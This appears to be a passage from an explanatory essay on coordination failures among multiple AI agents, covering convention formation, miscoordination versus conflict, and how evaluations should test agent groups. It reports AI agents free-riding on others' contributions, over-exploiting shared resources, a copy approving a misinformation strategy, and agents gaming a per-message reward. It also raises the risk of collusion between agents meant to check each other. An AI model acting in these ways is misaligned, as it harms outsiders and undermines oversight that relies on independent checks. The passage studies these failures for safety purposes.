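The outcome also depended on group size. Individual GPT-4o agents showed no clear preference between "White" and "African", but groups settled on "African" 60% of the time with three agents, 72% with ten, 98% with 100, and practically every time with 1,000. Individual Llama 3.1 agents preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay".

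A few chance matches early on can decide the outcome in a small group, but luck tends to average out in a larger one, where the outcome depends more on how the model responds to its recent experience. That response can favour a different word from the one the model would choose with no experience.

Flint and colleagues call these differences "collective misalignment", but say explicitly that they don't mean misalignment with human values. In the terms used here, the agents do well on both collective alignment and collective capability, because neither agent in a pair can gain at the other's expense, and a group that agrees on either word earns as much as possible. The result matters for safety because the people affected by a convention may care which one a group adopts, even if the agents don't. Suppose agents handling complaints could settle on either of two procedures that work equally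 well for them, but one treats customers worse. Testing a single agent or a small group might not reveal which procedure a large group would adopt.

Most of these results come from simulations. The researchers recorded how likely each model was to choose each word after every possible sequence of recent meetings, then used these probabilities in place of the model. They checked that this gave similar results to running the models directly. However, all the agents in a group used the same model, and any agent could meet any other. Groups that mix different models, or in which each agent meets only a few others, might behave differently.

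### Will better models solve coordination anyway?

If miscoordination disappears as AI improves, safety researchers may not need to spend much time on it. Hammond and colleagues distinguish miscoordination from conflict. They think it reasonable to expect miscoordination to become less common as AI systems get better at communicating and at reasoning about each other. They don't expect the same of conflict and collusion, which greater capability may make worse. They compare advanced AI systems to adults, who may be able to stop children from fighting but still fight among themselves.

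Some evidence suggests that greater capability doesn't eliminate conflict. Yadav and colleagues cite a study by Piedrahita and colleagues in which language models trained to reason were more likely to free-ride on others' contributions. Hammond and colleagues describe another experiment, in which 15 models managed shared resources such as fish in a lake. The best models kept the resource from collapsing in only 54% of runs. Both studies used models that are now old, but more intelligence doesn't remove the incentive to take more than one's share.

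The evidence that better models miscoordinate less is mixed. In Yadav and colleagues' experiment, capability did not predict cooperation, though eight models are too few to settle the matter. GPT-5.5 pairs came closer to matching a single programmer than GPT-5 pairs had, but they also had better tools for sharing code. Even perfectly intelligent agents can't coordinate their choice between identical options without luck or some difference to use, but this limit matters less in practice because most agents can have names and send messages. Hammond and colleagues' prediction is more plausible when agents have time to talk than when they have to act within seconds.

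Another argument for leaving coordination to developers is commercial. A company pays for the waste when its agents duplicate each other's work, so it has good reason to fix the problem without help from safety researchers. Anthropic's engineers fixed it in their research agents by giving them clearer instructions.

Solving coordination might also do little for the hardest problems of alignment. The essay *Solving coordination won't solve alignment* replies to a claim that a very advanced AI would have to solve alignment to use many agents. It argues that an AI coordinating copies of itself can use ordinary methods of supervision because the copies are no more capable than it is. Independent AI systems could rely on reputations, deposits they would lose by cheating, or detailed records of what each had done. None of these methods would show people how to shape what a new AI system wants,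 or how to supervise one more capable than themselves.

The essay is an informal argument without experiments, and it may understate how hard it is for copies to supervise each other. The agent that approved the misinformation strategy was a copy of the one that wrote it. But the essay's main point still supports treating the two failures separately, because progress on coordination should not count as progress on alignment. The essay acknowledges that some tools built for coordination may also help with alignment.

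### Why coordination still matters for safety

The commercial argument is strongest when one company controls all the agents and bears the financial losses from their mistakes. It is weaker when a failure is rare, when other people suffer the consequences, or when no single company can set the rules. All three conditions applied to the Überlingen collision, where no airline could decide for everyone whether pilots should obey the controller or TCAS.

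Hammond and colleagues expect AI agents to take on work in energy systems, transport networks and other critical infrastructure. Miscoordination there could kill people long before more capable models make it rare. A company can test whether its agents work well together, but it may never see how they behave with a competitor's agents. Preventing failures between different companies' agents may require a common standard, which a regulator or an industry body is better placed to set than any one developer.

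The harder objection to separate treatment is that people often can't tell which failure they are looking at. Yadav and colleagues' diagnoses of GPT-5-mini conflict, for example. Shen and colleagues' teams may also have either lost sight of the ethical limits or given them too little weight. When the diagnosis is this uncertain, a developer may do better to try several remedies than to choose one based on the diagnosis.

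This is sensible when the remedies are easy to apply and unlikely to do harm. Clear instructions, for instance, improved the output of all eight models that Yadav and colleagues tested. Other remedies are riskier. When the researchers rewarded agents for each piece of information they sent, some began sending unrequested information. This did no harm in the experiment, because there was no penalty for sending messages and duplicates earned no reward, but it could overload a real system. Opening a channel between agents that are supposed to check each other could be even worse. Finding out first why the group is failing matters more when a remedy could do more damage.

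### What an evaluation would have to measure

A single score for a group's success can't show why the group failed, or whether its success harmed anyone else. An evaluation would need several comparisons.

| What to find out | How to test it |
|---|---|
| What each agent is trying to achieve | Keep the available actions the same, but change who benefits from them |
| The best result the group could reach | Run a program that follows the best known policy with the same information |
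| How much missing information costs | Compare the group with a single agent that has all the information |
| How much poor coordination costs | Give the same agents a convention, a leader or a better way to communicate |
| Whether the agents can work with strangers | Pair them with agents that other developers trained |
| Whether the group harms others | Score the effects on outsiders separately from success at the task |
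| Whether agents cooperate when they shouldn't | Give them a chance to cooperate in a task that requires independence |

Sourbut and colleagues' work on measurement implies that the evaluator would have to observe the agents both alone and together. It would also help to test remedies in combination. Suppose a team completes 40 tasks with neither a shared reward nor a clear protocol, 50 with either one, and 90 with both. An evaluator who tested each remedy separately would conclude that neither mattered much, even though the agents needed both a reason to cooperate and a way to do it.

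Shen and colleagues used this kind of design to compare two models, each working alone and in a team. The four sets of scores let them distinguish a model that behaved better in both settings from one that was less affected by working in a team. Opus 4.5 behaved better in both settings in the news task, but in the consultancy and sepsis tasks its main advantage was that working in a team changed its behaviour much less.

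Flint and colleagues' results suggest that evaluators should also test groups of different sizes, including the size they expect to deploy. This could be expensive. METR estimates that it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models to investigate the Hugging Face incident alone. Simulations like Flint and colleagues' are much cheaper, but they work only when an agent's choices are simple enough to record in advance. In their experiment, an agent with two words and five remembered meetings had only 1,365 possible states. An agent that can write any message or run any program has far too many to list.
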